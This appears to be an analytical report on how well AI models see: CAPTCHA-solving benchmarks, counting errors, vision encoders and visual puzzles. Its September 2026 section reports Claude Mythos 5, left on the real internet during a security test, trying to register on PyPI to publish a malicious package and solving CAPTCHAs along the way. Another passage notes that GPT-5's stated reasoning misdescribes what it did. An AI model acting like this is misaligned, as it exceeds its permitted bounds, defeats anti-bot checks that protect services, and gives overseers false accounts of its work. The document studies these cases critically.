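- adding up dice
- turning an object to match another
- selecting the squares that contain an object

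The last of these resembles the Google grids on which, in Roundtable's trial, agents almost always failed.

Slightly later models did much better on some of the familiar types. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, solved every puzzle that required picking out an animal. Models also solved 80–90% of "bingo" puzzles, in which the solver swaps two squares to complete a line.

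Puzzles designed with these models in mind gave very different results. *Spatial CAPTCHA* (Kharlamova, He and colleagues, 2026) used generated questions about how a scene looks from another position, what lies behind an object and how a shape looks when rotated. People did far better than all ten models tested, the best of which answered 31.0% correctly on the first attempt. The paper first appeared in October 2025, so this figure is probably for models from that year.

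Liu and colleagues designed 27 new types of CAPTCHA and drew a test set of 519 puzzles from them. The solver might have to count holes, judge whether a shadow is plausible or recognise a shape that appears only when its parts move. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, in 31 seconds on average. The best agent, built on GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%. Gemini 3 Flash solved 3.2%, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 3.0%, and three other models solved about 1% each.

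GPT-5.2's 5.9% may represent only eight solved puzzles out of 135. Its scores on the individual types are all multiples of 20%, which suggests that it attempted five puzzles of each type. The run cost about $3,122, which would be about $390 for each puzzle solved.

The benchmark's design also accounts for part of the gap between people and models. Liu and colleagues tested a larger pool of CAPTCHA types on Gemini 3 Flash and kept a type only if the model solved fewer than 30% of the trial puzzles and people solved more than 90%. This selection affects Gemini 3 Flash's scores most directly, but it also lowers the other models' scores if models tend to share weaknesses. The result shows that in early 2026 designers could still find many puzzles that were easy for people and nearly impossible for agents. It doesn't measure how well an agent would do on a new CAPTCHA that nobody had chosen for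 its difficulty to machines.

### Changing a familiar puzzle

A less drastic test keeps the type of puzzle and changes the conditions. *HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification"; Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight agents and ten types of CAPTCHA, including distorted text, sliders, jigsaws and image grids. Each agent first saw the puzzles on a clean page and then on pages with other content around them. Five types also had a harder version, and for eight types the software also checked the record of the agent's clicks and movements.

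The table gives the percentage of puzzles that the three strongest agents solved. In the last two columns, the first figure is the average for the same types on a clean page.

| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder version (five types) | With checks on actions (eight types) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 97.8 → 62.0 | 88.0 → 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | 65.8 | 73.7 → 24.0 | 71.3 → 45.0 |
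| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 79.2 → 37.0 | 65.8 → 26.3 |

The harder versions are the most informative about vision because the task stays the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell by about two thirds on them, although someone who understood the normal version would understand the harder one immediately. People would probably do worse on the harder version too, and the main results include no human scores, so the fall doesn't measure the gap between people and models.

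Small differences in score on a single CAPTCHA type mean little. GPT-5.4's slider score rose from 68.5% on the clean page to 100% on the cluttered one, and it is hard to see how clutter could help. Its score for reordering picture tiles rose from 36.5% to 50.25% when Song and colleagues added the checks on actions, although these checks can only reject answers. Both rises must come from chance or from differences between the puzzles. Both are much smaller than Claude Opus 4.6's fall from 88.0% to 23.8%.

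### Seeing and acting

Recognising what a picture contains is no longer the main obstacle for the leading models. The five strongest agents in *HLL* read at least 97% of the distorted text on the clean page, although three weaker ones read between 42% and 83%.

**Locating a point exactly** is harder. GPT-5 solved a puzzle that involved selecting pictures of an animal more than 95% of the time. When *COGNITION* changed the task to clicking within 15 pixels of every visible eye, GPT-5's success rate fell to zero, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, managed 23.3%. Some clicks were imprecise, landing on the face but too far from the eye. Others were errors of perception, in which the model relied on what animals usually look like and clicked the cheek of an animal in profile, where a second eye would have been if the animal had faced the viewer. *COGNITION* argues that people would find the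 new version easy but gives no human scores for it, and a 15-pixel margin might well be difficult for someone on a phone.

The slider in *HLL* isolates precision better. Its harder version has a smaller handle and a narrower margin for error, but the visitor still has to find the same kind of gap. On that version, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 92.25% to zero, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 98.25% to 65.25%.

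*COGNITION* describes many failures as correct reasoning followed by wrong coordinates. This fits the icon puzzles, where GPT-5 typically named the right order but clicked 40 to 300 pixels from the targets. It fits other examples less well. In a puzzle that required marking the end of a path, GPT-5 described a careful trace to the "lower central-left area" and clicked at (565, 895), more than 700 pixels from the target at (290, 235). If the vertical coordinate counts down from the top of the picture, as it usually does, the click matches the description, but the path ends somewhere else. The model apparently lost the path or never followed it, and its account of a careful trace makes the failure look more like a pointing error than it was.

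**Tracking a changing state** is difficult even when each step is easy. In one *HLL* puzzle type, the agent restores a picture by swapping misplaced tiles. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 96.5% of the normal puzzles, which need one swap, but only 40% of the harder ones, which need two. If each swap had the same chance of success as in the normal version, it would have solved about 93% (0.965²) of the harder puzzles. Evidently, it is harder to work out where each tile belongs when four are out of place instead of two. This is a failure of reasoning about the picture as much as of sight, and a person would also need longer.

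**Comparing frames** is necessary in puzzles where no single image contains the answer. No agent solved any puzzle in two of Liu and colleagues' new types, which involve recovering an object's trajectory and following an object through time. But the agents received a still screenshot at each step, whereas people watched the movement. A person who saw only occasional stills might also do badly. The failure shows a limitation of the agent as a whole, but it is weak evidence that the model couldn't understand a moving scene if it received one.

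**Choosing and carrying out an action** is the part of solving a CAPTCHA that depends least on vision. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that faced a jigsaw, scrolled around the page and pressed the submit button without dragging any piece. They also tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 135 puzzles with different software connecting it to the browser. It solved none, two or six of them, depending on the software.

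Liu and colleagues conclude from results like these that interaction problems dominate. They also note that more reasoning helped Gemini 3 Flash very little, raising its score from 0.6% at the lowest setting to 3.2% at the highest. But perception failures would produce the same pattern, because thinking longer about a misread picture doesn't correct it. The hole-counting puzzles, on which all six agents in the study scored zero, suggest that perception matters a good deal. *COGNITION* later tested its seven model set-ups on hole-counting puzzles with typed answers and no browser to operate, and all 140 attempts failed.

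*HLL*'s checks on actions illustrate the opposite case. For example, they require a drag to be a continuous movement and reject clicks that fall at suspiciously regular distances from the centres of their targets. An agent could therefore fail for hitting every target in the exact centre. So most of Claude Opus 4.6's fall to 23.8% is not evidence about its vision.

GPT-5 solved none of *COGNITION*'s rotation puzzles at first but half of them after it received two solved examples, so it had failed partly because it didn't understand the task. But on the grid puzzles, the examples lowered its success rate from 30% to zero. In the four cases that *COGNITION* analysed, GPT-5 made a mistake that a person would be unlikely to make. It described the picture from an example, a street festival at night, instead of looking for a bridge or a bench in the new picture.

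### Two reports from September 2026

None of these studies included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos 5. Two reports on those models, published within a few days of each other, appear to contradict each other. Schneier compared the reports and wrote that "it's hard to know what to believe right now."

GPT-6 Astra completed all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game by Neal Agarwal that parodies CAPTCHAs. Sharif Shameem, a developer at OpenAI, ran the test. According to 爱范儿, players have to find Wally in a crowded picture, repeat a sequence in a game of Simon Says, draw a perfect circle and park a car. The news report *ChatGPT Astra прошла CAPTCHA* also describes levels where players pick out computer-generated faces among real photographs, give deliberately wrong answers and score at least 85% in a rhythm game. Astra operated the browser itself by clicking and dragging, so it succeeded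 at several things earlier agents had failed at, including exact positioning and keeping track of a sequence.

Many people would not get that far. One commenter on Schneier's blog was stuck on level 4, which asks for vegetables, and another replied that the accepted answers were carrot, onion and corn, "determined by trial and error". A third had looked up help for a different level. The game is harder for people than a normal CAPTCHA, but it is also more forgiving, because players can try again and find advice online. Astra completed every level, but it may have needed more than one attempt at some of them. The game was also already public, so parts of it may have been in the training data.

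The other report concerned a cybersecurity test in which a configuration error left Claude Mythos 5 connected to the real internet, where it tried to open an account on PyPI, an index of Python software, to publish a malicious package. Anthropic released a 1,022-page transcript of the model's reasoning. *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA* (Сизов, 2026) reports that when the website showed distorted characters, the model read "VyQbT" straight from the screenshot. This seems to contradict Dellinger (2026), who, in *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs*, took the transcript as proof that "squiggly letters are hard for machines to read".

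The model was slow to choose the odd one out. According to InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), it spent a long time comparing two almost identical crocodiles, did the same with frogs, and searched for the outline of a cat among gorillas. Dellinger says it repeatedly went over the same images and reconsidered its conclusions until the challenge expired. It also had trouble detecting that a CAPTCHA had opened in a new window, which is a problem with operating the browser rather than comparing animals.

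Reports differ on how much of the transcript this took up. Colin Fraser, a data scientist who drew attention to the episode, put it at "like 95%", which would be about 970 pages. Сизов writes that it took up hundreds of pages, the larger part of the transcript. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026) quotes a more specific account from the technology site TechCrunch, which mentions pages 45 to 140, pages 480 to 505 and a total of "about 150 pages of thinking" before the model understood the problem. The two page ranges add up to 122 pages, or 12% of the transcript, and 150 pages would be 15%.

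Fraser's figure looks like an offhand exaggeration, but the sources may also be counting different things. TechCrunch describes pages 45 to 140 as covering the model's work on a program for solving CAPTCHAs, so much of that stretch may not be about looking at images. None of these counts is a good measure of how hard the images were for the model.

### Time limits and tools

Time limits can explain part of the contrast between the two reports. The chance of passing a timed puzzle is

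P(pass) = P(correct) × P(in time | correct),

where the last term is the chance that a correct answer arrives before the deadline. Suppose a model answers 90% of odd-one-out puzzles correctly but finishes only 20% of those answers in time. It passes 18% of the puzzles. A person who is right just as often and nearly always finishes in time passes almost 90%.

InternetUA reports that Mythos 5 kept being rejected even after it had learned to solve the visual puzzles, because it reasoned for more than two minutes and the website's token, a temporary proof of having passed, had expired. A rejection like this is easy to mistake for a wrong answer. At one point the model had checked everything it could think of and still couldn't see what was wrong with its answers. If the answers were correct but late, looking at the pictures again would only have added to the delay.

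Most of Agarwal's levels don't seem to depend on speed, apart from a few such as the rhythm game. The benchmarks also gave models plenty of time. Liu and colleagues report that models with long reasoning could take 16 to 77 minutes on a single difficult puzzle, so even their few successes would have counted as failures under a two-minute limit.

A slow model may fail a timed CAPTCHA, but its slowness is ambiguous evidence about its vision. The same model on faster chips would meet more deadlines without seeing any better. However, most people compare two pictures of a crocodile without writing pages of reasoning. If a model keeps returning to the same images, its initial processing may not have extracted enough detail to decide, and more reasoning can't recover that detail. The transcript is consistent with slow hardware, missing visual detail, or both.

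The puzzles also differed. Agarwal wants players to finish his game, whereas hCaptcha, which delayed Mythos 5 but did not stop it, is designed to keep bots out and can change its pictures at any time. A model could be good at finding Wally but poor at telling two near-identical frogs apart, just as GPT-5 was good at selecting animals but poor at clicking on their eyes.

Tools can matter as much as the model. Astra used software designed for operating a browser. Mythos 5 was in the middle of a hacking test and, according to TechCrunch, had difficulty seeing the images, interpreting them and clicking on the right ones. GPT-4o solved all of the rotation puzzles from the darknet once it could call a short script, which is a counterexample to the assumption in *COGNITION* that tools can't help a model that fails to identify the right answer in the picture.

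Finally, neither report is a random sample of how its model does on CAPTCHAs. One began as a demonstration by an employee of the company that made the model, and people seldom publicise a demonstration that fails. The other came from an investigation into something that had gone wrong. We therefore can't use the reports to judge which model sees better. That would require giving both models the same new puzzles and browser software, and recording whether each answer was correct and how long it took.

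## Counting and fine detail

A model can fail a CAPTCHA because it clicks in the wrong place or runs out of time. Questions about still pictures test vision more directly, because the model usually only has to give an answer. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) tested six leading general-purpose systems on 55 benchmarks covering 34 visual abilities. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best on most of them. The table compares it with the other systems and with people on a scale from 0 to 100.

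| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | Other five systems | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 98.1 | 93.8–97.5 | 98.0 |
| Spatial relations in flat pictures | 96.0 | 79.3–89.1 | 95.8 |
| Spatial relations in depth or across several views | 89.6 | 66.8–77.2 | 94.1 |
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 64.0–77.0 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 69.6–80.3 | 94.0 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 69.6–72.7 | 98.9 |
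| Finding a described object in a 3D scene | 73.8 | 48.1–63.1 | 95.0 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 14.1–23.1 | 82.0 |

GPT-6 Astra reads text as well as people do and matches them on spatial relations in flat pictures. But it makes nearly three times as many mistakes in counting (17.3% against 6.0%) and four times as many in telling similar things apart (13.9% against 3.5%).

The human scores come from the benchmarks' own publications, so nobody tested the people and the models under the same conditions. The 98.9 for visual recognition, for example, is very close to the published human score for V*. Kang and colleagues' participants scored far below that score when they could not zoom in.

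The pathology gap largely reflects expertise. GPT-6 Astra could outline cell nuclei but often misnamed their type, and an untrained person would be unlikely to reach 82.0 either. GPT-6 Astra was also imprecise in geometry. Its depth estimates had about 1.4 times the error of a dedicated program, and its 3D reconstructions had 2.3 times the error. Rasheed and colleagues give no human scores for these two tasks, so general-purpose models trail specialised software on them but may not trail people.

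The 55 benchmarks include BlindTest, a 2024 set of simple drawings. Its makers called vision-language models "blind" because models then often couldn't tell whether two circles touched or how many times two lines crossed. Rasheed and colleagues report scores by ability rather than by benchmark, so their results don't show how much models have improved on BlindTest.

### How one model can score both 82.7% and 27.5% on counting

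Two months later, *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the eight models tested, both on counting (27.5%) and overall (65.6%). The scoring was generous because a question counted as correct if the model answered it correctly in at least one of three attempts (pass@3). On text reading, the same model scored 58.0%, compared with 98.1 in Rasheed and colleagues' evaluation.

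Su and colleagues wanted questions that are easy for people. Each of their 2,876 questions, 131 of them about counting, had to be clear, have only one right answer and depend on evidence in the picture. The answer had to be impossible to guess from the words alone, and three adults had to answer correctly and independently, each within 60 seconds.

After these checks, Su and colleagues removed questions that models already solved. This selection on failure can change a score greatly. Suppose a model answers 9,500 of 10,000 easy questions correctly, and a new benchmark keeps only the 500 that the model got wrong. If the model repeats its mistakes, it scores 0% on the new benchmark, despite scoring 95% on the original questions.

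Keeping only questions that people answer correctly can widen the gap further. Suppose people also answer 9,500 of the 10,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. They will be right on about 475 of the 500 questions the model failed. On a benchmark of those 475 questions, people score 100% and the model 0%, even though they did equally well on the full set. A benchmark of the 475 or so questions that the model solved and people failed would give the opposite result.

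Su and colleagues didn't keep only failures, or every model would have scored close to zero. But a more moderate selection could account for the whole difference between 27.5% and 82.7%. If a share k of the candidate questions is removed because the model solves them, and the model scores s on the rest, then

score on all candidates = k + (1 − k) · s.

With s = 27.5%, removing 76% of the candidates gives a score of about 83% on the full set. Su and colleagues don't report how many questions they removed, what standard they used or which models they checked against, so we can't do this calculation for the real benchmark.

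A benchmark selected this way can still reveal real weaknesses. If the model's 500 mistakes had been random slips, it would get about 475 of those questions right on a second try. A score that stays low means something about the questions consistently causes errors. In an earlier round of tests, Su and colleagues found that all eight models failed 61.8% of the counting questions on all three attempts. Eight models from different developers are unlikely to share so many failures by chance.

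The results therefore help identify what to improve. They don't measure how far models are from matching human vision, because that depends on how often such questions come up among all the things people can see. Rasheed and colleagues' 82.7 isn't a neutral average either, since they favoured benchmarks on which current models could still improve, but it is a better guide to ordinary counting than 27.5%.

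Accuracy also depends on the number of objects. If a model handles each object correctly 99% of the time and a single mistake makes the total wrong, it counts ten objects correctly in 90% of pictures (0.99¹⁰) but 106 objects in only 34% (0.99¹⁰⁶). PixMo-Count, one of Rasheed and colleagues' benchmarks, has only two to ten objects per picture. Kielar and Chaudhari's *Visual Thinking* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 got the exact number in 83.4% of those pictures. On *HoloCount* (2026), a counting benchmark, nearly all models tested do well on simple counting, often scoring above 85%, but even the strongest do much worse in dense scenes, where they tend to count too few objects.

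One of Su and colleagues' questions is how many rings have exactly the same colour as a marked ring. The answer is 106, but GPT-6 Astra gave 56, 78 and 121 on its three attempts. This is a clear failure, but the question seems an odd choice for a benchmark of things people find easy. Counting 106 rings in 60 seconds means counting nearly two a second while ignoring rings of other colours. Three correct answers would be hard to achieve unless the rings were arranged so that they could be counted in groups.

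Tests built from questions that models fail also go out of date quickly. For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked students on an AI course in October 2025 for questions that looked easy to people but that leading chatbots got wrong, and kept 235. One example of such a failure was drawing an analogue clock that shows a requested time. By 2026, the best models answered about 84% of the text-only questions correctly. They did worse on questions with pictures, where Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 66.9%, and no model got more than 60% on counting objects. Because the students had picked both kinds of question for being ones chatbots failed, the gap suggests that visual weaknesses have been slower to disappear. The comparison is rough, since only about 43 of the questions combine a picture with a written answer.

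### Cutting a picture into tokens

One possible cause of these errors is how a model takes in a picture. A vision encoder turns the picture into tokens, each a list of numbers that represents one small region. The language part of the model receives only these tokens, not the original pixels.

*ResVision* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined the encoder of Qwen3.8. The encoder cuts the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, exchanges information between them and then merges each block of four into one token. Each token therefore represents 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 colour values, with 2,048 numbers. This reduction is only moderate, so a token could in principle preserve a lot of detail.

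In practice, the encoder discards much of the fine detail. The researchers trained simple decoders to reconstruct coarse and fine patterns from the tokens. The decoders reconstructed coarse patterns well, but quality fell below the researchers' threshold once a pattern repeated more often than about every 42 pixels. The researchers also compared pairs of fine striped patterns with light and dark swapped. The encoder's first stage represented the two patterns very differently, but their final tokens were almost the same. The decoders were linear, so some fine detail may survive in a form they couldn't read.

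A photograph of a shoe shows how this can affect an answer. The shoe has four white stripes and is 63 pixels wide, so the stripes fall on two tokens. The model counted three. When the researchers enlarged the whole photograph fourfold, the stripes covered eight tokens and the model counted four. Enlarging a photograph adds no information, so the original must have contained what the model needed, but the encoding had made it hard to use.

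The squares can also cut through objects. In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Count*, Che, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to count black discs on a white background. Each disc was 14 pixels wide, and the networks divided each picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. They reached perfect accuracy after one pass through the training pictures when every disc was in the middle of a square, nine passes when the discs were in random positions, and 14 when the discs were on the boundary between two squares.

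All three networks eventually learned to count, so cutting up objects makes counting harder to learn but not impossible. The quick success with centred discs isn't impressive, because the network could have just counted the squares that weren't empty, a shortcut that would fail as soon as the discs moved.

To test the explanation, Che and colleagues added a component that combines information from neighbouring regions. On pictures of coloured polygons, the original network was 17.0 percentage points less accurate for larger numbers than for small ones. The new component reduced this gap to 0.1 points. A version with the same structure but no mixing between neighbours still had a gap of 12.9 points, so most of the improvement came from the mixing. This is good evidence about small networks and plain polygons, but large models trained on billions of photographs may have learned other ways to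 combine information from different regions.

### When the information is there but the answer is wrong

An encoder can preserve every object and the model can still miscount. Che and colleagues offer a mathematical reason, based on attention, the mechanism that decides how much weight each token gets. The weights always add up to one. If a picture has M tokens, n of them contain an object, and each of these gets r times the weight of a background token, then the objects' total share of attention is

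A(n) = nr / (M + n(r − 1)).

In a picture with 100 tokens and r = 10, going from one object to two raises the objects' share by 0.078, going from ten to eleven raises it by 0.026, and going from 20 to 21 raises it by 0.012. As the number of objects grows, neighbouring counts produce more similar shares, so a small disturbance can more easily lead the rest of the model to the wrong count. The formula assumes identical objects and a single attention unit, whereas real models have many units that could track objects in other ways. But it predicts the right pattern of errors, in which small numbers are easy to count and larger ones are increasingly uncertain.

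Zhan and colleagues found a clear case in which a model lost information after the encoder had captured it. They put 6 to 20 simple shapes in a strip ten tokens long. A linear classifier could get the right number from the encoder's output every time. The full model was right at least 93.3% of the time when there were fewer shapes than tokens, 26.7% when the numbers were equal, and never when there were more shapes than tokens.

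As the model counted, the peak of its attention moved along the strip by about one token per number. With 18 shapes in 12 tokens, the peak reached the tenth token at the count of 15 and stayed there. Apparently, the model had learned to count by stepping from token to token, which doesn't work if one token holds several shapes.

*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) looked for the correct count inside four small open models, with one to eight billion parameters, using probes, which are simple programs trained to read a particular fact from a model's internal activity. On pictures with one to nine objects, the probes could often recover the true number even when the model gave a different one. They also read the true number best at an earlier stage of processing than they did the model's answer.

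A probe might do the counting itself from raw visual information, in which case its success would be little evidence of what the model knows. Two findings make this less likely. Some of the simplest probes did about as well as a more powerful one, and shifting the models' internal activity toward the right answer improved their counting, while random shifts worsened it. Shifting the activity isn't a practical remedy because it requires knowing the right answer in advance. But the researchers also trained a detector to predict when the model was wrong, and asking the model again in those cases raised accuracy by up to 15.6 points.

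These results fit with the encoder losing fine detail. Clear shapes on a white background survive encoding, and errors in counting them come later, but narrow stripes on a distant shoe may not survive in a usable form. We can't tell from a wrong count alone whether the encoder lost the detail or the error came later.

### Looking once and looking again

People usually count a crowd by moving their eyes from one group to the next, keeping track of what they have counted and looking back if they lose their place. A vision-language model normally encodes a picture once, as a set of tokens. It can reuse those tokens throughout its reasoning, but it can't get new ones without a tool for enlarging part of the picture.

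This limitation would matter most for pictures that a short description cannot replace, such as tangled loops to count or mazes to trace. Three people averaged 96.1% on 85 such questions of 17 kinds, taking about half a minute per question. GPT-5.5 was the best of six models from mid-2026, before GPT-6 Astra, but it answered 10.6% correctly and got none right in 11 of the 17 kinds. It scored 2.4% without reasoning, so reasoning brought a small improvement for nearly a hundred times the cost.

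The models also undercounted by more as the pictures became more crowded. When they had to follow a path through several points, they usually lost it within the first two steps. These early errors suggest that the models had trouble seeing where the path went, because errors caused by the length of the task would probably come later.

The questions all target one suspected weakness, so the 10.6% score doesn't measure vision in general, just as the 27.5% score doesn't measure counting in general. It does show that leading models of mid-2026 failed almost completely at some visual tasks that are trivial for people. It doesn't establish that they failed because they encode the picture only once. A model with better tokens might need fewer looks, and a model that could look repeatedly might still look in the wrong places.

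### Expectations that override the picture

Models learn from text that lobsters have two claws and that words follow the usual spelling. This knowledge helps when a picture is unclear but leads to errors when the picture shows something unusual. Part of *HoloCount* tests for this with pictures that contradict such expectations. Gemini models were less affected by these expectations than other models. The benchmark also includes pictures with none of the objects in question, and larger models tended not to answer "zero" for these. Perhaps being asked to count made them answer as if something was there.

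In one example from Su and colleagues, a jagged speech bubble in a comic contained "cirto", but four leading models all read it as "Grito", the Spanish word for a shout, on all three attempts. "Grito" suits the bubble and is nearly an anagram of "cirto". Favoring a word that fits the context would make the models more accurate on an ordinary comic, by correcting for smudged or badly drawn letters.

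When an image loses detail, a model can fall back on what it expects to see. The shoe on which the model counted three stripes comes from VLMsAreBiased, a benchmark of pictures that depart from what models expect. Shoes from a famous sports brand have three stripes, and the model may have filled in that familiar number when the stripes took up only two tokens. Enlarging the photograph gave it enough detail to count four.

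Enlarging pictures helps some models much more than others, so poor detail may not explain all their errors. Zhan and colleagues developed a method that enlarges each picture according to how fine its details are. On VLMsAreBiased, it raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score from 43.2% to 59.0% and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's from 62.2% to 75.0%. But Kimi K3 gained only 2.6 points and GLM-5.3-Flash 0.9, and both still got about half the questions wrong. Either those two models still answer from expectation when the picture is clearer, or the method didn't recover the detail they needed.

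### Do zooming, cropping and code close the gap?

Enlarging a picture helps with some tasks but hardly at all with others. Across 29 benchmarks, Zhan and colleagues' enlargement method raised the average scores of four models by 0.7 to 2.7 points. On the counting benchmark CountQA, two models gained about a point and two got slightly worse. Letting the models choose parts of the picture to crop and enlarge raised their CountQA scores more, by about two to seven points over a single look at the original, but they still scored 63–74%.

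Cropping can also confuse a model, because it has to work out where in the picture the crop came from. In one test, models located an enlarged crop correctly only 40–48% of the time. Accuracy rose to 72% when they also received the whole picture with the crop's location marked. Providing both images beat ordinary cropping by 1.5 to 4.8 points on average over the 29 benchmarks, but on CountQA it helped two models and hurt the other two. Better views evidently don't solve the problem of keeping track of what the model has already counted.

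Kielar and Chaudhari let Claude Opus 5.5 zoom in on pictures, crop them and divide them into tiles, and compared it with SAM 3, a specialised model that finds and outlines every instance of a named object. They also tested their own system, in which a small vision-language model suggests what SAM 3 should look for.

| Pictures | Measure | Claude Opus 5.5 | SAM 3 alone | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
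| 2–10 everyday objects | Exact count | 83.4% | 87.2% | 89.1% |
| Car parks seen from above | Average error | 1.9 cars | 9.5 cars | 1.5 cars |
| Fruit of several kinds | Average error | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Green citrus among leaves | Average error | 16.2 | 26.3 | 14.1 |

SAM 3 counted small numbers of everyday objects more accurately than Claude, in about a hundredth of the time. It counted cars in car parks badly when given the whole picture at once, but dividing each picture into four tiles cut its average error from 9.5 cars to 1.6. Claude was almost perfect on the fruit, where the hard part was knowing which fruit to count. SAM 3 often failed to recognise "sweet apple", and the combined system had the same problem as a result. Kielar and Chaudhari give no human scores, so we can't tell from these results how any of the systems compares with people.

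On a benchmark with up to 3,731 objects in a picture, Claude often counted a few small areas and estimated the total from them. Its average error was 10.5 objects, compared with 14.8 for the combined system. When the researchers counted only the objects Claude had individually marked, its average error rose to 30.1. A person faced with thousands of objects might well estimate too, so estimating isn't a sign of poor vision. But a fairly accurate total doesn't show that the model found the objects.

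Rasheed and colleagues also report that tools improve GPT-6 Astra's counting with little overhead. The model points to each object and then counts the points. This gives it a record of what it has counted, as a person might keep by ticking objects off with a pencil.

Writing code made a much bigger difference to the 85 questions that require repeated looking. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5% without tools and 50.6% when it could write and run its own image-processing programs. Each question took it about 14 minutes and cost $7.63, whereas people scored 96.1% without tools, taking half a minute per question. The programs worked well for tasks that reduce to measurement, such as comparing two outlines, but shadows and rough textures easily caused errors, which the agents often failed to notice. In one maze, the code of an agent built on another Claude model classified a shadowed hedge as an open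 path. The agent accepted the resulting route, even though the program had drawn it on the picture straight through the hedge.

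## New visual puzzles

Counting and maze-solving are old tasks, and a developer who learns that a model is bad at them can train it to do better. A test of the second reading of perceptual parity, the ability to handle new visual tasks, therefore needs puzzles unlike the training data.

A puzzle can have new images, a new rule, or both. A maze drawn this morning is a new image with an old rule. A photograph of a Walmart storefront is an ordinary image, but few models can have been trained to judge whether the T in the store's sign would land on a stop sign if it fell straight down. New images test whether a model has memorised answers, while new rules test whether it can work out what to look for, as people do when asked an odd question. Puzzles that combine the two are the most demanding, but when a model fails one, it is unclear whether the image or the rule caused the failure.

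### Puzzles that children can solve

In January 2026, Chen, Xie and colleagues published 388 questions of 22 kinds in *Baby Vision*. The questions involve telling similar shapes apart, following lines, understanding three-dimensional objects and continuing visual patterns. The researchers took about 100 examples from children's textbooks and tests of visual development, searched the web for similar pictures and wrote questions about them. They kept a question only if two experts independently agreed on the answer.

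Only the questions are new. The pictures were already online, and mazes and spot-the-difference puzzles are common on the web, so unfamiliarity is a weak explanation for the low scores. Chen and colleagues also don't describe removing questions that models could solve, so the gap is unlikely to come from selecting questions that models failed.

Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered 94.1% of the questions correctly. Without tools, Gemini 3 Pro answered 49.7%, GPT-5.2 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 14.2%. The researchers also gave 20 of the questions to 80 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro beat the three-year-olds but trailed the six-year-olds by about 20 points. The comparison with particular ages is rough, because 20 points is a difference of four questions and all the children came from one school population.

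One question shows a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core, each joined by a winding line to one of three rubbish bins. The lines cross several times. A person follows the cup's line with a finger or by eye and, at each crossing, stays on the line that continues smoothly. The cup goes into the blue bin, the newspaper into the yellow one and the apple core into the green one.

Gemini 3 Pro put the cup in the green bin and the apple core in the blue one. In its written reasoning, the cup's line ran down the left side, along the bottom and up to green, while the apple core's line went left and then down into blue. It matched the newspaper to the correct bin by elimination, so that answer isn't evidence that the model traced any line correctly. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model switched lines at a crossing. That would explain why exactly two endpoints were swapped, although a model's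 written reasoning may not describe how it reached its answer.

The rule of this puzzle is obvious, so misunderstanding the task is unlikely to explain the failure. Both models also did much worse than people across the questions about connecting lines, where people scored 89.5%, GPT-5.2 31.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 13.2%.

Chen and colleagues blame a "verbalization bottleneck", arguing that models convert a picture into something like language before reasoning about it, and that language can't preserve the exact course of a line. Their evidence is thin. If putting the path into words were the main obstacle, models that draw their answers should do better, but the three image generators they tested on an adapted set of questions all scored 0% on the mazes and the line-connecting puzzles. This result doesn't support the explanation, though it doesn't refute it either, because the generators may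 have been worse at seeing or at drawing. The work on vision encoders suggests that a model may also lose the detail before it converts the picture into language.

Scores on BabyVision then rose quickly. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, published results for five models that could write and run Python programs. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 90.5%, and the lowest score was 81.2%. Like the January scores, these are averages over three runs, but the tools differ, and the adults who scored 94.1% had no programs to help them. A program can compare two shapes pixel by pixel or search a maze systematically, so some of the 41-point rise over Gemini 3 Pro comes from the programs. Moonshot gives no BabyVision scores without Python, so it is unknown how much.

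### What a picture implies

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark of 522 tasks about things that a scene implies but doesn't show. Of these, 288 use pictures and 234 use silent videos. One task is to judge whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, and another is to explain why someone stopped running after a bus. As in Spatial CAPTCHA, some questions involve another point of view.

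The pictures and videos come from public collections, so a model may have seen some of them before, but people wrote every question for the benchmark. Guo and colleagues rejected questions that needed specialist knowledge or that anyone could answer by enlarging part of the picture. Three reviewers in turn also had to approve each task. Of the 3,466 tasks, 15.1% passed.

Twenty people answered 93.1% of the tasks correctly. GPT-6 Astra did best of 25 models, with 53.6%. It had no tools, and it scored 6.6% with the pictures and videos removed, so it could guess few of the answers from the words alone. The review process probably raised the human score by discarding questions on which people disagreed. That can't account for most of a gap of nearly 40 points, but it means the benchmark partly measures agreement with people. One question is whether two more books would fit on a shelf in front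 of a light blue one. GPT-6 Astra answered no, because there was too little space. The reference answer is yes, if someone first pushes the other books along and stands them upright.

Guo and colleagues also sorted 8,573 wrong first answers from 24 of the models by cause. They attribute 53% to errors of perception, such as misjudging a size or the way someone is facing, 41% to missing or misreading something the scene only implies, and 5% to faulty reasoning from correct facts. On the face of it, the models reason well but have trouble seeing.

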